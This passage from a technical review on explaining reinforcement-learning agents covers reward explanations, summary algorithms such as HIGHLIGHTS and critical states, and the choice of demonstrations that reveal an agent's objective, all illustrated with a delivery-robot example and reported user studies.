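$U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average expected reward over patches that neither of them has seen. With $H = 1$ only the visible patch counts, and as $H$ grows the unseen patches come to outweigh it.

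In simulations, instructions were best for a single visible patch, where they earned the highest possible average reward, 1.75, but descriptions did better over more patches. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a shorter paper by the same researchers, found that simulated guides who could use both kinds of message used only descriptions once $H$ was above 2. The tourist usually can't follow an instruction to take a particular mushroom, because it grows in only 28 of the 84 patches. A description of a colour applies more often, because 64 of the patches have at least one mushroom of that colour. In one simulation of a long trip, the best message was about green mushrooms, although the first patch had none.

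People behaved much as the model predicted. Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants, kept the 99 who passed their checks, and had each of them advise 28 tourists. The participants knew how many unseen patches (zero, one or three) each tourist would go on to visit. They favoured instructions when there were none and descriptions otherwise. The one departure from the model was that they often preferred a true description to an exaggerated one that would have earned the tourist more. This matters for explanations because a system that selects messages only by their effect on the user's predictions might well choose a useful falsehood.

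In these experiments, people tell an agent what they want. The experiments don't test explaining an agent to a person, so applying the result there is an inference. Part of it carries over well. Someone watching the robot approach one mud cell needs to know only what it will do there, while someone who will supervise it in several yards gets more from learning that a mud cell is as bad as three extra moves.

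But the tourist has an easier job than the supervisor. Her pick doesn't affect the next patch, so if she knows what the features are worth, she can see at once which mushroom to take. The supervisor has to work out the best route through a whole yard before she can predict the robot's next step. The tourist also wants a good mushroom, whereas the supervisor wants to know what the robot will actually do. If a fault makes the robot turn left at every gate, an accurate description of its objective will lead her to the wrong prediction, and one example of what it does at a gate will correct it.

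### Studies that state the objective directly

Sanneman and Shah have studied how well different explanations help people understand a reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets out their plan to compare explanations based on features and their weights with explanations based on behaviour. They reported the results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). As the number of features grew, people understood less and had to work harder. Giving them the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related features. For complex reward functions, abstraction was also associated with a lower workload, and people rated it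 more favourably.

"Understanding" can mean two things here, so the case for just telling users the objective may be weaker than it looks. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four measures of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's, and found two underlying components: agreement on the features and their weights, and agreement on what to do. In the delivery robot example, a user can have one kind of agreement without the other. A user who thinks the robot loses 2.5 points for a mud cell has the wrong weight, but she predicts both the short and the long detour correctly, as would anyone whose guess lies between 2 and 4. A user with the right weights can still add up a route's points wrongly.

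A later experiment measured both components. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, showed participants a simplified map of the rewards in a grid of 5 by 5 cells. The map divided the grid into between one and eight coloured regions. The researchers scored each map on two quantities:

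$$\text{complexity} = I(X;Z), \qquad \text{distortion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_i - y_i\right)^2$$

$X$ is the cell and $Z$ is its region on the map. Complexity is the number of bits of information about the cell that its region provides, so a map with one region has a complexity of 0 and a map with eight has at most 3. In the formula for distortion, $n$ is the number of cells, $y_i$ is the true reward in cell $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the best guess of that reward given the cell's region.

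The best maps group cells with similar rewards. Among these maps, more regions always meant less distortion, so the researchers could not have used them alone to separate the effect of the number of regions from that of distortion. They also made maps that grouped cells by column or row, which had just as many regions but revealed little about the rewards.

Fifty-one people took part, and the researchers excluded six for failing attention checks or giving incomplete answers. Each participant saw one map for a grid with random rewards and another for a grid in which the reward fell steadily with distance from one cell. After each map, they ranked features by importance to the reward, drew the best path they could from a start to a goal, and filled in a standard workload questionnaire.

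The ranking score is based on comparisons between pairs of features. It is the number of comparisons that the participant's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. For the delivery robot, the true order is stairs, mud, ordinary move. Someone who answers mud, stairs, ordinary move gets two of the three comparisons right. Together the two rankings contain four different comparisons, so the score is 2/4. The path score runs from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

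| | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Rewards that fall with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |

The figures are rank correlations, where −1 means that one quantity always falls as the other rises. Unsurprisingly, people do better with a more accurate map. The more useful results are that extra detail seems to require more effort, an effect that was also significant when the researchers combined the two grids, and that the map's accuracy predicted people's rankings better than their paths. Even in a grid of 25 cells, understanding the rewards did not seem to carry over fully to planning with them.

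In a second experiment, with 47 participants, the rewards depended on how much blue a colour contained, and the path task was to collect coloured samples. Sanneman and colleagues again found that distortion correlated with the ranking score, but they found no significant correlation with the path score. They suggest that the more complicated display may be the reason. If so, the problem was the modality of the instruction rather than its type.

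These experiments varied the level of detail in one kind of explanation, so they can't show whether a few well-chosen examples would have worked better. Participants also planned their own paths, which is the same as predicting the agent's path only if the agent plans perfectly.

Adding a second kind of explanation may not help either. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two kinds on 124 people who watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Saliency maps marked the parts of the scene that influenced the agent, and reward bars showed how much of each kind of reward it expected from an action. Only people who saw both explanations understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. But using both was disproportionately demanding, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action less accurately than any other group.

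### A procedure for choosing

No experiment described here compares all eight types on the same agent, so any procedure involves some judgement. This order of steps seems sensible:

1. List the predictions the user will have to make. If they concern one known situation, show her the action there and stop. If she will face many situations, a rule, the objective or a set of examples will go further.
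2. Cross out the types that the system can't supply. Without a reward function there is no objective to state, and without named features there are no readable rules.
3. Before stating an objective, check that the agent acts on it. Compute the best action in a sample of states and compare it with what the policy does. Wherever they differ, the user needs an example.
4. Ask a few people who don't know the agent to predict its actions from the objective alone. If they get the weights right and the actions wrong, replace the objective with a rule or add worked examples. If they can't keep track of the features, group some together.
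5. Look for places where the agent's choice changes, and show an example from each side. If the user's safety depends on a state, include it even if she would probably guess the action.
6. Choose the modality last, and keep it the same when comparing two types.

A supervisor who looks after the delivery robot in several yards needs one sentence saying that a mud cell is as bad as three extra moves, and three examples: the short detour, the long detour and the stairs. A gardener who only sees the robot at one muddy corner needs a single example of what it does there.

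## Selecting important states and key actions

A designer can pick three examples for the delivery robot by hand because she understands the robot. If a robot has 80,000 states, or learned its policy by trial and error, she needs a program to pick the examples. Most such programs score each state by how much the choice of action matters there.

### Four ways to score a state

The usual importance score is the one from Torrey and Taylor's work on teaching, the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

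$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Amir and Amir illustrate the score with driving. Missing a turn in a city hardly matters if the driver can take the next one and arrive at about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

Variants of the score replace the worst action with something else. Subtracting the second-best Q-value gives the loss from the mildest possible mistake. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value, which gives the expected loss from acting at random for one step. They also propose a measure that needs no Q-values, the entropy of the policy:

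$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Under this definition, a state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold or its best Q-value exceeds its average Q-value by more than one.

The delivery robot always takes the best action, so its policy has zero entropy everywhere, and every state would count as critical under the entropy measure. A less reliable version that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$ allows a useful comparison. The table uses the Q-values of three options in each situation.

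| Situation | Q-values | Best − worst | Best − second | Best − average | Entropy (low = critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the stairs | −5, −7, −21 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0.37 |
| Short detour | −6 (dry), −7 (mud), −8 (back) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Long detour | −7 (mud), −8 (dry), −9 (back) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Open floor | −3, −5, −5 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.67 |

The stairs rank first on every measure, although they tie with the open floor on best minus second-best, because the mildest mistake in both places wastes one step and takes another to undo. The two mud junctions never rank above the open floor, and they rank last on three of the four measures. Yet they are the only situations here that could show a user how the robot weighs mud against distance.

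An agent's trade-offs show up in states where two options are nearly equal, but importance scores are low in those states because either option would do. Adjusting the formula will not fix this. Importance scores therefore suit a supervisor who wants to prevent accidents better than one who wants to predict everyday behaviour.

### HIGHLIGHTS, step by step

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm by Amir and Amir, applies the best-minus-worst score while the agent runs. With the settings they used for Pacman, it works like this:

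1. Run the agent and keep the last 40 states and actions in memory.
2. Compute the importance of the current state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add this state. If it is full, find the clip with the lowest score and replace it if the current state scores higher.
4. Let the agent run for 10 more steps, then save the 40 steps in memory as the clip. The clip shows 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and 10 steps after it.
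5. Consider no other state until 50 steps after the one just added, so that clips don't overlap.
6. Continue until the agent has played 50 games.

The algorithm never has to store a full recording, and a designer can run it during training with no added overhead. If a very important state comes 20 steps after one that has just entered the summary, though, the algorithm misses it, because the earlier state's clip has ended but the waiting period has not. A similar state will probably come up again in 50 games, but a rare event might not.

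A bigger problem is that HIGHLIGHTS can fill a summary with clips of the same situation. Suppose the delivery robot's summary has a budget of three clips and the waiting period never blocks a clip. The robot meets the open floor (score 2), the short detour (2), the stairs (16), the long detour (2) and then, on later trips, the stairs twice more. The first three situations fill the summary. HIGHLIGHTS rejects the long detour because it doesn't beat the lowest score. Each later visit to the stairs replaces a clip that scored 2, so the user sees three clips of the robot walking past the stairs.

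*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the score to two Pacman scenarios in which the agent tries to eat all the food and avoid a ghost. In both, the important states have Pacman right next to food, where eating it and moving away have very different values.

Amir and Amir address this problem with a second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one, for example by the distance between their lists of features, and compares the new state's score only with that state's score. A less important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state scores higher. On the robot's run, the algorithm compares the later visits to the stairs only with the first visit and leaves them out because none scores above its 16. The summary keeps the open floor, the short detour and the stairs.

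That is better, but the long detour is still missing, because it resembles the short detour and has the same score. The algorithm has discarded the one example that would show a user that the robot sometimes enters mud. A designer could include the agent's action in the similarity measure, so that similar-looking states with different actions count as far apart. Both junctions could then appear in the summary, but the long detour would still have to score higher than the clip it most resembled.

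### The Pacman experiments

To test whether these summaries help people, Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people on Mechanical Turk saw summaries of two agents side by side and chose one to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. The clips hid the game score. Each participant compared every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of play.

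A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the clips from the start of play with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct choice under two methods. For example, if 60% of choices were correct with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that 78% were correct with the other method.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
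|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the start of play | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, repeated | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

The largest ratio mostly reflects a weak baseline. Clips from the start of play were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on, because participants who chose wrongly often described it as reckless. Random clips are a fairer comparison. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS significantly outperformed them only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but in the second it did so for all three pairs.

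Variety helped most when participants chose between the two weakest agents, which was the hardest choice. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost, an event included in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. The two algorithms did not differ significantly on the easier pairs.

People's confidence was a poor measure of how well they had understood. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Participants also justified some choices by citing single events, so Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how often a situation occurs. This would help people avoid giving one event too much or too little weight.

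The task was to recognise the better player, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next. Someone who sees Pacman eat a ghost, or notices that most of the board is clear, can choose correctly without being able to predict any moves. Amir and Amir suggest measuring prediction in later work. Their algorithm has nevertheless become a standard point of comparison. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with 20 clips drawn from 300 runs, as the benchmark for its summaries in words.

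### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang and colleagues had a different user in mind, one who decides whether to put a robot to work and then supervises it. They propose showing her the states that the robot's policy treats as critical, with the action it takes in each. She compares these with the states she considers critical herself, and can find three kinds of error:

- **A wrong action:** the policy treats the right state as critical but does the wrong thing there.
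- **A false negative:** the policy does not treat a critical state as critical. A self-driving car might have no strong preference for stopping at a red light.
- **A false positive:** the policy treats a harmless state as critical, such as slowing down when the car in front is still far away.

If she finds no obvious error and uses the robot, she can rely on the same examples to decide when to step in. She can leave it alone in states that don't matter to her and in critical states like those she has seen it handle. She should take over if it reaches a critical state that was missing from the examples.

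Huang and colleagues first used the video game Pong to test how people respond to each kind of error. They divided 72 people on Mechanical Turk among six conditions. Five groups each saw a different hand-built set of critical states: one correct set, one with a wrong action, one with a false negative, and two with false positives of different strength. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six positions. Participants had already agreed that only two of these positions were critical.

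A wrong action clearly lowered all three ratings (trust, willingness to use the policy, and belief that it could manage without help) compared with the correct set. False positives and false negatives did not lower the ratings significantly. They seemed to make people take control somewhat more often in the critical positions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

This result matters for all summaries, because each one leaves out nearly everything the agent does, and people may not notice a missing example even if they notice one that shows something wrong. Even among people who saw the correct set, almost half would still have taken control in a critical position, although they had seen the policy act correctly in similar ones.

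The second study used two policies trained to drive on a simulated motorway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed at similar average rates, once per 700 and 640 steps respectively, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each and took the most critical 10%. To avoid near-duplicates, they sorted these states into ten groups based on how similarly the network's last hidden layer represented them, then showed the most critical state from each group.

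Sixty people, in three groups, saw both policies through critical states, randomly chosen states or a one-minute video. Those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made that distinction. The trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences were not significant.

In the same data, people who saw critical states were less inclined to take control of *either* policy than people in the other two groups. Huang and colleagues see this as building trust. That may be welcome for the better policy, but the weaker policy fails in two of the traffic situations tested, and a supervisor should be more ready to intervene there.

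### Moments that matter for other reasons

An agent's behaviour can be worth showing even when its choice of action has little effect on the outcome. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, choose clips by several criteria, most of them unrelated to the gap between Q-values.

| Element | How the program finds it | What it may show |
|---|---|---|
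| Frequent and infrequent situations | Counts visits to each state | Routine behaviour; places the agent avoids or has hardly explored |
| Certain and uncertain situations | Measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the actions | What it has learned well; where it may need help |
| Minima and maxima | Finds states whose value is no higher, or no lower, than that of any state observed to follow | Trouble; success |
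| Sequences | Finds a likely path from a minimum to a maximum | How the agent gets out of trouble |

The measure of uncertainty is entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\ln \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

$N$ is the number of actions, and $\hat{\pi}$ is how often the agent took each action, as a share of its visits to the state. Sequeira and Gervasio count visits both during and after training, so that states where the agent found it hard to learn still stand out.

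The delivery robot shows why that history can be necessary. Under the finished policy, each step brings the robot closer to the drop-off, so the next state always has a higher value than the current one. Every state before the drop-off would therefore count as a minimum in a recording of that policy. Including steps in the wrong direction from training would remove some of these false minima. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that their method has little information to use if an agent's behaviour is very predictable.

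The program also selects for variety among the clips. When a summary is full and a new candidate appears, it tries leaving out each clip in turn and keeps the set with the highest product of the largest and smallest distances between two clips. Each clip fades in and out around its important moment, because users sometimes couldn't tell which moment mattered.

The test used Frogger, a game in which frogs cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent was well tuned and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from too far away, became overcautious and reached level 2. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting across, and never left level 1. After exclusions, 77 people each watched short videos made with 6 of 11 kinds of summary and rated how far each of the three agents could get and how much help it needed.

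The table compares the ratings of the three agents with their actual performance. A distance of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the largest possible mismatch. The calculation can magnify small differences between ratings, so only large gaps are meaningful.

| Clips in the summary | Distance for "can reach advanced levels" | Distance for "needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
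| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Half minima, half maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries of only common situations gave people an accurate idea of how far the agents could get but a poor idea of how much help they needed. Summaries of only rare situations had the opposite effect, and a mixture worked for both questions. But more variety did not always help, as summaries with all six kinds of clip did badly and left people least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think that combining all six confused people, and that the three clips of rare, adverse or uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were. The single sequence did well for its length and left people most confident.

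No summary conveyed what was wrong with the agent that avoided the river. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere equally, when its real problem was that it would not jump onto the logs. Clips can only show what an agent does, so they could not show this directly. The scoring also missed the problem, because Sequeira and Gervasio decided where an agent needed practice by counting its deaths in each part of the game, and an agent that never enters the river never dies there. A participant who correctly answered "the river" would have moved the result further from the standard set by those counts.

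### Ranking whole runs

F and colleagues use the same gap between the best and the worst Q-value to rank complete trajectories. They multiply the gap $\Delta Q(s)$ in each state by a weight $R(s,a)$ and average the result over the run $\tau$:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Delta Q(s)\,R(s,a)$$

They tried several weights, including the entropy of the policy and how far the chosen action stood above the average. The best results came from dividing the value of the current state by the value of the final one, which was meant to capture closeness to the goal. In the spacecraft-landing task, the five top-ranked runs earned 207 points on average and took 319 steps. With the gap alone, the top five earned 117 points and lasted the full 1,000 steps allowed. In the task of swinging up a jointed arm, the difference was tiny, 68.8 steps against 70.

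To check that a top-ranked run was good, F and colleagues forced the agent to take a different action at one state at a time, then let it follow its policy again. When the score included their weight, every alternative run for the arm took longer and every alternative landing earned less. When the score used the gap alone, some alternatives turned out better than the top-ranked run.

These tests show that the score finds successful runs, which is useful for explaining why a route was good. But successful runs may not make a good summary, because users also need to see ordinary behaviour and mistakes. F and colleagues did not test their explanations on people.

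The formula also causes two problems for the delivery robot. First, averaging hides rare dangers. If nine steps of a trip score 2 and one step beside the stairs scores 16, the trip's average before weighting is only 3.4. Second, the preferred weight requires a nonzero final value, but the robot's value at the drop-off is zero because no penalties remain. If we instead use the last state before the drop-off, with a value of −1, a state five moves from the drop-off gets a weight of 5 and a state two moves from it gets a weight of 2. The weight is then largest far from the goal, although it is meant to favor states near the goal. F and colleagues also tried rescaling values between a known minimum and maximum, which would avoid this problem, but in the landing task that version did little better than the gap alone.

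### When the Q-values are wrong or missing

Because Amir and Amir calculate a state's importance from the agent's Q-values, a summary can leave out the agent's worst mistakes when the agent misjudges its actions. Suppose the delivery robot has wrongly learned that the stairs are a shortcut and gives that step a Q-value of −4. Its other actions still have Q-values of −5 and −7. The robot will step onto the stairs and fall, but the state's importance is only 3. With correct Q-values, the importance would be 16.

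The Pacman results may partly reflect this. Participants found HIGHLIGHTS significantly more helpful than the other summaries only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the weaker agents had fewer skills to show, and that their less accurate Q-values may have led HIGHLIGHTS to select worse moments. As a remedy, they propose combining the importance scores of several agents, which helps as long as the agents don't share a mistake.

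A designer with a simulator can also measure the consequences directly. She tries every action from each candidate state, lets the policy continue and adds up the rewards that follow, much as F and colleagues did when they forced a different action. This replaces the agent's estimates with actual results, but it takes many runs and works only if the simulator includes the danger. Alternatively, experts can mark the states they consider critical, and the designer can include these whatever their scores. Their list would also help with the false negatives that people in the Pong study barely reacted to.

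Some agents, such as a robot with a hand-coded policy, have no Q-values, but simulation works for them too. If the policy gives probabilities, the designer can use entropy, but entropy measures how predictable the agent's choice is, not how much depends on it. For example, a robot that turns left at every gate because of a fault has zero entropy there, whether or not the direction matters.

Huang and colleagues therefore trained their policies with a method that rewards random behaviour wherever it does little harm, which encourages a policy to strongly favour one action only where the choice matters. They still found Q-values more reliable in practice, because a policy's choices can be random without changing what the agent does. For example, if a simulator reduces every steering command above a limit to that limit, the policy can spread its choices over many commands that all have the same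 effect.

The visit counts used by Sequeira and Gervasio need neither Q-values nor probabilities. Saulières's survey describes another method, by Sreedharan and colleagues, that identifies landmarks (intermediate points that an agent seeks to reach) and the order in which the agent reaches them. For the delivery robot, the pick-up point would be a landmark, but the mud junctions would not.

### Choosing the alternative

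Amir and Amir themselves point out another weakness of measuring a state's importance by the gap between its best and worst actions. A task with many possible actions often includes one so bad that the agent would never consider it. For example, a car on an empty motorway could always swerve into the barrier, so every state in the drive gets a high score.

The variants avoid this but have other weaknesses. If there were two equally good ways past the stairs, with Q-values of −5, −5 and −21, best minus second-best would be 0, and the summary would omit the danger. Best minus average would still detect it, with a score of about 5.3, but harmless options lower that score. If the robot had ten actions beside the stairs, with Q-values of −5, −21 and eight times −7, the score would be 3.2, compared with 6 if only one action had a value of −7. Amir and Amir suggest trying the variance of the Q-values,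 but harmless options lower that as well.

A key action avoids the problem by naming the alternative. If $b$ is the action that the designer wants to compare with the agent's choice, the score is

$$D(s,b) = Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s,b)$$

If $b$ is the worst action, $D$ is the importance score again. Setting $b$ to the action the user expects is more useful. The user who believes that the robot always makes the fewest moves is wrong only at the short detour, so $D$ is 1 there and 0 in the other three situations. The score therefore selects the short detour, which none of the four importance scores would have done.

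If that example convinces her that the robot never enters mud, the gap for the short detour drops to 0 and the gap for the long detour rises to 1. Two rounds therefore produce the pair of examples she needs. If she came to believe that the robot uses the stairs, the stairs example would come first, with a gap of 16. The choice of examples depends on the user's beliefs, which the designer can only guess.

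## Selecting examples that reveal the agent's objective

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) assume that someone who watches a robot tries to infer its objective and then uses that to predict its next action. On this assumption, the best examples are those from which the objective is easiest to infer. Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and researchers mostly use it to let robots learn what people want. Huang and colleagues reverse the roles, so that the robot knows the objective and the person has to infer it.

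Much of what an agent does doesn't help people infer its objective. A self-driving car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane at the speed limit, whether it is built to drive aggressively or cautiously. The difference appears when it has to merge next to another car, where an aggressive car cuts in front and a cautious one brakes and goes behind. Similarly, the delivery robot's path across open floor doesn't show how it treats mud.

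A user who is told only the agent's objective still has to work out how the agent will act. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) expect people to find this hard. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers that describe its objective.

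### What one route reveals about the mud

Suppose the user knows that the delivery robot loses 1 point for each move and an unknown number of extra points, $m$, for each mud cell it enters. (The true value of $m$ is 3.) She sees the robot make the short detour, taking six dry moves instead of four moves through one mud cell. If the robot takes the route that loses the fewest points, then 6 is less than $4 + m$, so $m$ is more than 2. When she sees it go through the mud to avoid a dry route of eight moves, she learns that $4 + m$ is less than 8, so $m$ is less than 4.

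The same reasoning works for any reward that is a weighted sum of features. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a result by Ng and Russell, which for whole routes amounts to this:

$$w^\top\left(\mu_{\text{agent}} - \mu_{\text{alternative}}\right) \geq 0$$

Here $w$ contains the feature weights, and $\mu$ contains the total of each feature along a route. In general these totals are expected and discounted, but for the delivery robot they are plain sums. The robot's features are moves and mud cells, with weights $w = (-1, -m)$. For the short detour, $\mu_{\text{agent}} = (6, 0)$ and $\mu_{\text{alternative}} = (4, 1)$. The difference is $(2, -1)$, which gives $-2 + m \geq 0$.

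| What the robot does | Its route (moves, mud) | Alternative (moves, mud) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids one mud cell for 2 extra moves | (6, 0) | (4, 1) | $m > 2$ |
| Crosses one mud cell when the dry route is 4 moves longer | (4, 1) | (8, 0) | $m < 4$ |
| Avoids three mud cells in a row for 8 extra moves | (12, 0) | (4, 3) | $3m > 8$, so $m > 2.67$ |
| Crosses three mud cells in a row when the dry route is 10 moves longer | (4, 3) | (14, 0) | $3m < 10$, so $m < 3.33$ |

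(The formula also allows ties, such as $m = 2$ in the first row, which the table leaves out.)

Three mud cells give tighter bounds than one because the robot's choice depends on three times the unknown cost $m$. Two mud cells in a row are no better than one. The robot avoids them when the dry route is four moves longer and crosses them when it is eight moves longer, which again puts $m$ between 2 and 4. When the dry route is six moves longer, the two routes cost the same.

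Demonstrations can reveal only the weights' relative sizes. If every penalty were ten times as large, the robot would behave the same way, so we have to fix one weight, here the penalty for a move. We also have to exclude an objective with no rewards or penalties, since every route would be optimal under it.

The user may not need a very precise answer. Any $m$ between 2 and 4 gives the right prediction in a yard where the possible routes differ by at most two mud cells. Brown and Niekum therefore aim to teach the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all weights for which the agent's policy is optimal, rather than the exact weights. A user whose estimate falls in that set can find routes as good as the agent's if she plans well.

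### Exact and approximate users

The bounds assume that the user compares routes perfectly. Huang and colleagues treat her as someone with beliefs about several possible objectives, which she updates after each example:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate objective, $P(\theta)$ is the user's initial belief in it, and $\xi_i$ is the agent's trajectory in the $i$th situation. $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is how plausible she finds that trajectory if $\theta$ is the objective. An exact user sets this to 1 if the trajectory is optimal for $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so a single trajectory that is suboptimal for a candidate rules it out for good.

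Real people may not notice that a route is slightly worse than the best one. Huang and colleagues model this in two ways. A user with a threshold rejects a candidate only if the trajectory she saw is more than a distance $\tau$ from the one that the candidate would produce. A user with graded beliefs rejects nothing, but makes a candidate less likely as that distance $d$ grows:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

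They tried three measures of the distance between two trajectories: the difference in reward, the average physical distance, and whether both follow the same strategy. Under the last measure, any two ways of going around the mud count as the same.

For example, suppose the user thinks $m$ is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. If $m$ were 1, the robot would not make the short detour, because the muddy route would score 1 point higher. If $m$ were 5, it would not go through the mud to avoid the long detour, because the detour would score 1 point higher. The table compares an exact user with a graded one who measures distance in reward, with $\lambda = 1$.

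| Examples seen | Exact user's belief that $m = 3$ | Graded user's belief that $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Short detour | 50% | 42% |
| Short and long detour | 100% | 58% |
| The same pair twice | 100% | 79% |

Repeating an example helps the graded user but teaches the exact user nothing new. A user with a threshold of 1 point learns nothing from either detour, however often she sees it. She needs an example with a wider margin, such as the robot making eight extra moves to avoid three mud cells. If $m$ were 1, crossing the mud would lose 5 fewer points than the detour, so she can reject that value.

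Huang and colleagues select examples with a greedy algorithm, which adds the situation that most increases the user's belief in the true objective. It stops after ten examples or when no other situation would increase that belief. Because the algorithm scores beliefs instead of predictions, it can find the pair of mud junctions. The short detour raises the user's belief in $m = 3$ even if their predictions haven't improved yet.

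An example leads exact users to reject the same candidates wherever it appears in the sequence. The same is true of threshold users who start with no preference between candidates. Adding an example later therefore never produces more new rejections than adding it earlier would have. A standard result for problems with this property guarantees that the greedy algorithm's examples lead users to reject at least 63% as many candidates as the best possible set of the same size. The guarantee does not cover graded users.

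Two of Huang and colleagues' assumptions are more questionable. They assumed that people benefit from several examples, and chose the values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ that made the algorithm select the most, rather than measuring people. They also update beliefs over a fixed list of candidate objectives, so the model can't represent a user who believes in an objective outside the list. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) addresses this second problem by resampling the candidates as the user learns, which concentrates them on the objectives she is likely to believe in.

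### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested their models with a simulated self-driving car in 21,216 motorway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. The cars could get in each other's way in three types of situation, when the self-driving car had to merge into the other car's lane, came up behind it, or had it close behind. The self-driving car had two strategies for each type, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it. In the remaining situations, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other car.

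The exact model selected a single example, in which every other candidate objective would have led to a slightly different trajectory. A user who makes exact inferences could identify the objective from that example alone. The approximate models selected more examples.

Participants on Mechanical Turk saw the examples selected under the exact model or one of five approximate ones. They then picked the car's trajectory from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was its confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. The analysis covers the 161 of 191 people who passed an attention check.

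The best approximate model combined a threshold with physical distance, and people who saw its examples scored significantly higher than people who saw the exact model's (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The number of examples shown doesn't explain the differences, since it was unrelated to the scores (r = 0.03). Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the results, so the p-value overstates the evidence. In a follow-up with 28 more people, those who saw the best model's examples didn't score significantly higher than those who saw eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

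People did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it, but if they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who watched the car merge in front of another car tended to think it always would. Similarly, a user who sees only the short detour may conclude that the robot never enters mud.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for each strategy that the examples cover:

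$$P(\theta^* \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) + \lambda_c \times (\text{number of strategies shown})$$

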